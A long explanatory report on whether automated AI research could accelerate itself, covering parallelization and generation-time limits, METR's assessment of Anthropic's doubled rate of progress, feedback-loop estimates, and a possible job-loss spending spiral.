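Jones's equation already allows for duplicated effort, but in it, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. With an exponent of 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they must find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

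Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, which is anything that lets people or AI systems divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits useful research effort.

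AI research is hard to speed up partly because one calculation in a training run often has to wait for another. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each one still takes as long as before. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one AI model share the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

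What happens after automation depends on how quickly this technology improves:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result when the returns to research are high enough for an explosion |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research labour and other inputs | The explosion happens as the usual models predict |
| Slower than research inputs but faster than the technology being researched | An explosion still happens, but takes longer |
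| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Nobody has measured which row applies to AI. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records instantly and new copies need no training. This could produce a large jump in useful research effort when they take over research, but a single jump would not keep pace with a workforce that keeps multiplying.

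Trammell proposes giving AI agent groups of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress from the same starting point over the same period. Holding the starting point and time fixed would separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group can usefully be with those tools.

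### How short can each round become?

Even perfectly coordinated researchers need some time to build and train a successor. Ord shows that a minimum generation time rules out infinite capability, because only a finite number of generations fit into the time available and each adds a finite amount.

Growth can still be very fast. Suppose capability starts at 1, each round takes six months, and each round adds the square of the current level. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two and a half years. The growth rate rises with every round, so this is faster than any exponential, but every value is finite. If the same feedback acted continuously instead of in rounds, capability would reach infinity after six months.

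Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with Moore's law, the historical tendency of computer chips to double in performance about every two years. If AI systems took over chip design, and faster chips made them think proportionally faster, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, and the one after that six months. With each doubling taking half as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings would take four years in total.

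Now suppose nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in under three months. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, and every later one takes another three months. By the end of year four, chips are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on they become 16 times faster every year. Growth accelerates until the rounds reach their minimum length and then becomes exponential, though far faster than before. (In practice, Moore's law has also needed ever more researchers and money, and physical limits would eventually stop it.)

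Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink toward zero fast enough to keep their total length finite. Rounds of 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (a year divided by the number of the round) shrink too slowly, so the total time grows without limit. Ord doubts that rounds of AI research can shrink fast enough. An AI system might improve the software tools around it within seconds, but such improvements soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

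This makes literally infinite progress unlikely, but it does little to ease concerns about safety. If automation made progress ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, a decade of advances would still arrive every year. Safety researchers and governments would have less time to respond, and a company a few months ahead could gain an enormous lead. Ord also warns that larger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

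### Choosing what to research

People may be needed longest to decide which research is worth doing, a skill AI researchers call *taste*. AI systems have plenty of computer code to learn from but much less material showing how good researchers choose their projects, so taste is hard to teach them. Cunningham and colleagues cite mixed evidence on current systems. In one study, AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, while another found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

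A shortage of compute is less serious if a laboratory has better taste in choosing experiments. Suppose it has enough compute to run 100 large experiments a month, and five of them produce something useful. If better judgement raised that number to 20, the laboratory would learn four times as much from the same chips. The largest possible gain is 20-fold, which would require every experiment to succeed.

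If AI lacks taste, it will probably improve some parts of AI development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster, and smaller gains where checking takes more, such as designing new kinds of model. This could produce a temporary burst of progress. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, total efficiency doubles and then stops improving until someone makes progress on the other process.

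### Tests of each bottleneck

A laboratory could measure the experiment bottleneck by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Labour would have to change by a large factor to distinguish between these values of ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour multiplies the speed of research by 1.41 if ρ is zero and by 1.38 if ρ is −0.4, a difference that few experiments could detect. Multiplying labour by 100 would make research 10 times as fast if ρ is zero and 3.9 times as fast if it is −0.4. If a hundredfold increase in AI labour brought close to a tenfold speed-up on the same chips, compute would not yet be holding research back much.

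Scale dependence would matter less if a laboratory's training efficiency kept improving at the usual rate after its largest training runs had stopped growing. The worry about data would also ease if, at the same laboratory, AI systems produced most of the new training material and the models kept improving at tasks where they already surpassed experts.

If parallel work were only loosely limited, groups of 10,000 agents in Trammell's NanoGPT test would gain nearly as much from doubling in size as groups of ten. Research taste would be a weak bottleneck if AI systems chose projects that succeeded as often as those chosen by a laboratory's best researchers, given the same compute and enough time for results.

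Ord recommends that governments consider requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for reinforcement learning. If these times kept falling by a similar proportion from one model to the next, they would still be some way above their minimum. If they levelled off while each new model improved on the last by about the same proportion, growth would be becoming exponential.

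## What does the record of AI-assisted research show so far?

AI systems already do much of the routine work of AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. The strength of the research loop depends on how much this help speeds up research and how much more each better model helps.

### Trials, surveys and counts of code

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. It described a follow-up trial in February 2026 (METR, 2026) and published a survey of technical workers that May (METR, 2026). Anthropic has also surveyed its staff and measured how much code they merge.

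| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Time per task with AI, compared with working without it | 19% longer |
| METR follow-up, reported February 2026 | The same | Some speed-up, size unknown |
| METR survey, spring 2026 | Workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Researchers' own estimates | About 4 times the productivity |
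| Anthropic's merged code, second quarter of 2026 | Code per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 | 8 times as much |

In the first trial, the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent more time per task with AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker. METR believes that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026, but it calls its follow-up "only very weak evidence" for how much more. For the follow-up, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

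Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. Workers in METR's survey recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when the trial found a slowdown. The people and tasks were different, but the gap is a reason to expect self-reports to be too high. The upward trend in the survey may be more reliable than the level. The same workers put the figure at 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

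Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and relied on a staff survey as evidence. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found this evidence inadequate, because the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

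### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten days, four for coding and six for running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 days, so research is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave six days of other work.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of this kind. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time and each project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most double the code produced. METR researcher Kwa (2026) compared several standard economic models, and in all of them the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, and more of one can partly make up for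 less of the other, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output (the square root of eight).

Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. The assumption is doubtful because people write more speculative code when code is easier to produce. One reader commented on Kwa's post that they were testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Counts of code therefore can't show how much faster research has become. Measuring that requires looking at how fast the models are improving.

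### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

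The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

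When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. At that rate, a year produces about 17 months of progress at the old pace, compared with 23 months at a rate of 1.9. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would be less reliable.

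Including unreleased models also affects the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump in an otherwise steady trend. Adding Anthropic's internal models made that reading much harder to defend and raised the company's own recent estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

Even the lower figures exceed what some forecasters expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so whatever was holding research back was weaker than he had assumed. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave an 8 percent chance. A doubling at one company within 14 months doesn't refute either estimate.

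### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the 80 percent figure is right, Anthropic's rate of progress would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

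Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both training compute and software, and if each supplied half, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software improvements require experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate is that researchers today would have to work ten times as fast.

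A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth far more than having ten times the staff. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence, because self-reports tend to be too high and Cotra's calculation starts from METR's doubling.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts by a pseudonymous author, offers a rival explanation. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by trial and error to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor a year later, so the company may have been late to benefit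 from the same training method.

This would help explain why the figure for all developers is lower. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of OpenAI's acceleration. Epoch AI had also found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Future changes in the growth rate could help distinguish the two explanations. A new training method would produce one jump in the rate, while AI assistance that improves with every model could produce more. A steady rate would be harder to interpret, because Cotra argues that AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

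In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI made researchers faster but attributes less than half of the acceleration to this. A company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if labour and research compute both double, progress doubles and compute accounts for 45 percent of the increase.

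This is compatible with METR's confidence about training compute, since a laboratory can expand its experiments without expanding its training runs unusually fast. It matters for the debate about a software intelligence explosion because only the acceleration that would have happened without the extra compute is evidence for one.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

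METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted, and so, as Mowshowitz notes, is its analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't see how closely it examined experimental compute, data or other possible limits. The finding applies to only one company and one year, but it still deserves some weight because METR saw internal data on training compute and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

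The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much redaction can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it judged the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

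A doubling of the pace of progress is the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A model crosses it if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its findings that the company had already met it.

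### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress could accelerate without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each appear to triple every year. For the last term they use 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. The condition then becomes:

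1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

If training compute stays the same, gaining one point takes about 15 percent more software efficiency. With a return to research of one, the next improvements are then about 15 percent harder to find. A better model has to offset that added difficulty to keep the pace steady, and more than offset it to speed up progress.

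To see how much models have helped so far, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no measurable help at the start and take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 as the end point. The gain per point is then:

ln 4 / 16 = 1.386 / 16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9 percent per point. The product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, well below one. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, so the true average was probably even lower.

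However, this average could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The middle term has the weakest evidence of the three, because no study has measured how much more research a slightly better model makes possible. It can be estimated from spending, though. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, the term equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, times a multiplier that Cunningham and colleagues put at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. A laboratory would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. But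 the multiplier comes from a 2023 study of much older models, and laboratories publish almost nothing about what share of their research spending goes to running AI.

Uncertainty about the return to research could also reverse the result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the 9 percent observed. If it grows only 1.5-fold, the threshold is 42 percent. The figure of 6.5 is more reliable, but it assumes that better software raises capability in the same way as more compute. If many software improvements need ever larger training runs to raise capability, the figure is too high for a fixed stock of chips.

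METR's assessment suggests that the 9 percent figure is out of date. If the gain for Anthropic's researchers really rose from fourfold to twelvefold, its natural logarithm rose by 1.1. That rise passes the threshold if the models gained fewer than seven points in between, or fewer than about 3.6 if labour accounts for only half of research effort. The reported gains come from different kinds of self-report, so they can't establish whether the threshold was passed. The loop has probably become stronger since the period that Cunningham and colleagues studied, but compute and staff were growing too, and the fast progress might not sustain itself without that growth.

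### Acceleration in easily checked tasks

AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, and much of AI research is work of this kind, so the research loop could accelerate while AI remained mediocre at less clearly defined jobs. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call *narrow capabilities*, and not those that matter to the wider economy, which they call *broad capabilities*.

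Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they benefit from better algorithms. Suppose the combined feedback on software has a strength of 1.2, so software progress accelerates, but each further 1 percent of efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3 percent less responsive to the next gain. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below the threshold of one, so software would keep accelerating but broad capabilities would not.

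METR's assessment can't rule this out, because most of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Models' abilities were also uneven in recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI. They generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often failed at complicated debugging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

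AI also seems to be getting better at judgement. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. A narrow system could also discover something with broad uses, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### How a growth spurt ends

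AI might also accelerate only some parts of its own development. In the simplest case, the part it accelerates has little room to improve. For example, if the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations already use half of a chip's theoretical speed, no AI can make them more than twice as fast.

A spurt can also end because the parts that AI has not improved become the limit. For example, two processes might each use half of the compute, with AI able to improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement raises it by only 9 percent more, because nearly all of the compute now goes to the other process. A one percent improvement in the first process raised overall efficiency by 0.5 percent at the start, but raises it by only 0.01 percent after both tenfold improvements.

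During such a spurt, the growth rate rises just as it would in a lasting acceleration. A laboratory could tell the two apart earlier by recording which improvements AI contributes. If nearly all of them make existing models cheaper to run and few involve new designs or training methods, the acceleration probably won't last. People who use AI to optimise algorithms have often seen its gains shrink quickly, which fits this pattern. But a system that runs out of easy improvements in one area may become able to work on another, and a series of short spurts could add up to sustained acceleration.

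### What laboratories would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues drew up a list of measurements that companies could share without publishing their methods. These would do the most to show whether the brakes on research are holding:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each model since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving, which the return to research depends on |
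| Algorithmic gains measured at several model sizes | Whether software would keep improving if training runs stopped growing |
| Spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI for research, by year | Which inputs are growing, and whether one is taking over the budget |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How much of the extra research effort comes from people |
| Total research spending, with an index of what its inputs cost | How fast research effort as a whole is growing |
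| Performance of AI agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems, at different budgets | Whether AI can do research alone, and how soon extra spending stops helping |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced, by type | Whether the acceleration is narrow |

None of these directly measures how much more research a better model makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure this, in which some teams use a more capable model than others. The effect of a one-point difference in ECI would be hard to detect, so a laboratory would do better to compare models five points apart. Teams with the better model should then get about 1.5 times as much research done at the historical average of 9 percent per point, or about 2.2 times as much if the loop is at the threshold for sustaining itself.

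## Could job losses feed on themselves through lost spending?

Better AI lets companies do the same work with fewer employees, but the people who lose their jobs are also other companies' customers, and their lost spending drives the displacement spiral.

CitriniResearch published the best-known version of this story on 22 February 2026, written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

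The layoffs begin in early 2026. At first, profits and share prices rise, as companies hoped, and companies spend the extra profit on more AI. Many displaced professionals take lower-paid work, which pushes down pay in those jobs too, and people who still have jobs save more in case they are next. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, software companies begin to default on their loans in the third, and share prices crash in November. By June 2028, labour's share of US output has fallen from 56 to 46 percent in four years.

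In its memo, CitriniResearch says this reinforcing loop has "no natural brake" because the cause, AI, keeps getting better and cheaper throughout the slump. In an ordinary recession, by contrast, the cause fades. After builders put up too many houses, for example, construction slows, interest rates fall, and building picks up again.

### The spiral in numbers

The memo doesn't give a loop gain, but an example with invented figures shows what the claim requires. Suppose people spend 90 percent of wages, while companies and their owners spend 50 percent of profits, counting investment as spending. If companies replace workers who earn 100 and keep the whole saving as profit, spending falls by 40, from 90 to 50.

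Each unit of lost sales then has two effects. It is lost income for somebody, which cuts later spending by 0.4 (taxes, unemployment benefits and imports absorb the rest). It also leads companies to automate another 0.5 of wages to protect their profits, which removes 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, more. The loop gain is therefore:

0.4 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6

Each loss is 0.6 times the one before, so the losses (40, 24, 14.4, 8.6 and so on) add up to 40 / (1 − 0.6), or 100. The loop runs away only if companies automate at least 1.5 units of wages for each unit of lost sales, because the ratio then reaches 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1 and the losses stop shrinking.

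| Change to the example | First loss | Loop gain | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Companies and owners spend 70% of profits | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Companies and owners spend 30% of profits | 60 | 0.7 | 200 |
| Weak sales have no effect on automation | 40 | 0.4 | 67 |
| Weak sales make companies put off automating 0.5 of wages | 40 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Lost income cuts later spending by 0.6 | 40 | 0.8 | 200 |

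None of these loops runs away, but the largest total is five times the smallest.

A figure of 1.5 would be hard to reach. Suppose a company loses $1 of sales and saves 50 cents on materials and working hours it no longer needs, so its profit falls by 50 cents. If AI costs 30 cents for each dollar of wages it replaces, automating 71 cents of wages restores the profit. The loop gain is then about 0.69. To automate $1.50 of wages, the company would have to cut its costs by $1.05, more than the $1 of sales it lost. A frightened company might do that for a while, but it would be reacting to more than the lost sale.

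However, spending could keep falling even with a gain of 0.6. If better AI lets companies replace another 100 of wages every year, spending drops by a further 100 every year, because each improvement starts a new round of losses. The memo combines layoffs caused by better AI with layoffs caused by weak sales, but only the latter belong to the loop. Better AI would cause layoffs even if sales were strong. "No natural brake" reasonably describes AI progress in the scenario, but the memo doesn't show that it describes the loop.

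In the memo, a two percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by three to four percent, although white-collar workers account for only about 75 percent of that spending. If two percent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by 1.5 percent. The rest of the drop would have to come from layoffs concentrated among the highest earners, or from pay cuts and caution among people who still have jobs.

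### Where the saved wages go

The people and companies that own and supply the machines spend money, even if, as CitriniResearch jokes, the machines themselves spend nothing on discretionary goods. In the memo's example, a company that paid $100 million for staff and $5 million for AI now pays $70 million for staff and $20 million for AI. Of the $30 million it saves on staff, half goes to AI suppliers and half is left as profit. The AI suppliers spend money on chips, electricity and staff. Some of that money would leave the country, though, and in the scenario the economies of Taiwan and Korea do very well from chips.

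The memo calls the missing demand "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The term is misleading as accounting, because GDP counts goods and services that somebody bought, plus unsold stock, so a lasting boom in GDP means that somebody is still buying. If owners save their gains and nobody borrows the money to invest, companies cut production and GDP falls too. The memo's timeline has a boom with stagnant wages in 2026, followed by a recession in 2027.

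Cheaper goods also make up for some of the lost wages. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that AI would lower prices, so households could spend what they saved on something new. Farming once employed 30 to 40 percent of workers and now employs 2 to 5 percent, and the spending moved to other industries.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas works out what would happen if people did not find new things to buy. In the example, output starts at 100. Workers receive 60 percent of it and owners receive the rest. Workers spend 90 percent of any extra income, and owners spend 20 percent. Together they also spend 38 regardless of income. AI then reduces workers' share of output to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. The fixed spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want.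 Output falls to 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

In this example, output can shrink without a collapse in labour's share. If fixed spending rises only to 40, output falls below 100 once labour's share drops below 57 percent. If lower prices raised fixed spending by 30 percent, labour's share would have to drop below 44 percent before output fell below 100. Whether output shrinks therefore depends heavily on how people respond to lower prices, and Imas thinks they would keep finding new things to want.

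The example also assumes that nobody invests the owners' savings. When Imas includes investment, it has to rise from 15 percent of output to over 50 percent to prevent a slump. Interest rates might not be able to fall far enough to encourage that much investment. Imas concludes that AI could hold back growth by weakening demand, but probably wouldn't make the economy shrink.

How much owners spend from their gains depends partly on how rich they are. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, notes that the richest tenth of Americans hold 87 percent of company shares. Federal Reserve estimates suggest that the top fifth of earners spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. From these figures, Bayraktar calculates that each dollar AI adds to the value of shares raises spending by only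 about 1.6 cents.

The 1.6 cents that shareholders spend from each extra dollar of wealth can't be compared directly with the 90 cents that workers spend from a dollar of wages, because an extra dollar of yearly profit can add far more than a dollar to shareholders' wealth. If investors value a company at 25 times its annual profit, an extra dollar of profit each year adds $25 to its share value. If the 1.6 cents is a yearly rate, shareholders then spend about 40 cents more a year. This is not far from the 50 percent in the arithmetic above, but it lasts only while share prices hold up. A fall of 38 percent, as in the memo, would remove much of that spending while workers were also cutting back.

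### Do weak sales speed up automation or delay it?

Companies would presumably buy less AI as they lose customers. CitriniResearch argues that companies pay for AI out of the wages they save, so their AI budgets can grow while their total costs fall. This argument is more convincing for AI rented by the month than for machinery bought in advance.

Some evidence suggests that recessions speed up changes in how companies work. Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared job advertisements across American cities after the Great Recession. Employers in harder-hit cities raised their skill requirements more, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. The increase came with more investment in equipment and was strongest in routine office work. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*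 reports their warning that such changes come in bursts, which can leave many workers with outdated skills at once.

This supports the direction of the memo's link but gives little evidence of its strength. The loop gain depends on how many dollars of wages companies automated for each dollar of lost sales, which skill requirements in job advertisements do not measure. Some wages in routine office jobs also rose relative to others, so not all of the remaining workers lost out.

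Weak demand can also discourage the investment that automation needs. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy in which AI lets machines take over more tasks. This would normally make companies want more machines. But if nobody offsets the fall in workers' spending, companies expect lower sales, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly, leaving investment unchanged. In a slump, companies might therefore automate with existing computing power while investors stop paying for more.

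Within three weeks of the memo, Chen (2026) modelled the spiral in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, with disappointing sales speeding up automation. In the model, labour's share of income holds up if new kinds of work appear fast enough, settles at a lower level if they don't, and collapses if AI improves too quickly. Chen calls the model a stress test and does not forecast a collapse.

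### Why companies might not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), explains why companies might not stop laying off workers in time, even if every company can see that layoffs will hurt sales. In their model, a company that replaces a worker keeps the entire saving, but the worker's lost spending is spread across all the companies in the market.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same job for $30, so the company saves $70. New jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of the worker's pay, and workers spend half of their income in this market, so the companies in it lose $35 of sales between them. If there are seven equal companies in the market, the one that automates weighs its $70 saving against only $5 of lost sales.

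The model also includes the cost of fitting AI into a company, which rises as the company automates harder tasks. With one set of costs, each of the seven companies automates 65 percent of its jobs, although their combined profit would be highest at 35 percent. Some automation still raises combined profit because each replacement saves more than the market loses.

When the group's loss is larger than the saving, companies face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. If automating a job saved $40 but cost ten competitors $60 of sales between them, or $6 each, a company would gain $34 by acting alone. If all ten did it, each would lose $20 per job it automated. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each company would do better by breaking it. More competition makes this worse, while a monopolist would bear the full loss and take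 it into account.

This explains excessive automation well, but it doesn't produce a spiral. In the basic model, a company's desired level of automation doesn't depend on what its competitors do, so layoffs at one company reduce other companies' profits without causing them to lay off more people. Companies also choose how much to automate only once. And they always sell everything they make at whatever price customers will pay, so lost demand lowers prices and profits instead of leaving offices and factories idle.

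The result also depends on how much of the saved wages owners spend and how much displaced workers earn in their next jobs. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing in the market. In the $70 example, the problem would disappear if they spent half of their profits there. It would also disappear if displaced workers found equally well-paid jobs. If they found better-paid ones, companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers are unlikely to recover their full earnings, because people who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

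### How job losses could reach lenders

The memo's largest losses come after the spiral spreads to finance. Many software companies charge a fee for each employee who uses their product. A customer that cuts 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences, and the software company can no longer repay loans that were made on the expectation of steady revenue. Some of these loans are *private credit*, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. The memo puts total private credit at $2.5 trillion. Life insurers have invested households' savings in the same loans. When the loans default, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, and some insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market.

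Job losses could also feed on themselves through the $13 trillion of American home loans. Lenders approved these loans assuming that borrowers would keep earning roughly the same income, often for 30 years. In the memo, a product manager earning $180,000 a year becomes an Uber driver earning $45,000. Borrowers like this cut back on everything else to keep up their payments, so their spending falls long before they default.

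Down payments give lenders some protection. The memo describes borrowers who put 20 percent down, and house prices that have fallen 11 percent in San Francisco, the worst-hit city it mentions. For every $100 of the purchase price, a house there would still be worth $89 and the owner would owe at most $80, so most owners could still sell and repay the loan. CitriniResearch accordingly describes a mortgage crisis as a danger still ahead in June 2028.

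Finance matters because gains add up when several loops affect the same spending. If defaults made lenders more cautious, and that cut another 0.2 of spending for each unit already lost, the gain would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the total loss would double to 200. If it cut 0.4 instead, the gain would reach one, even with companies automating only 0.5 of wages per unit of lost sales. A runaway therefore seems more plausible through a credit crisis than through automation alone, but the memo only describes this link and doesn't estimate its strength.

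### A slump, a smaller share for workers, and lost jobs

People who argue about the spiral often treat three different outcomes as one. In a slump, the economy produces less than it could because people and companies aren't buying enough. When labour's share falls, wages make up a smaller part of total income, which can happen while output and wages both grow. Unemployment can also rise among particular groups, such as junior programmers, while the economy as a whole does well.

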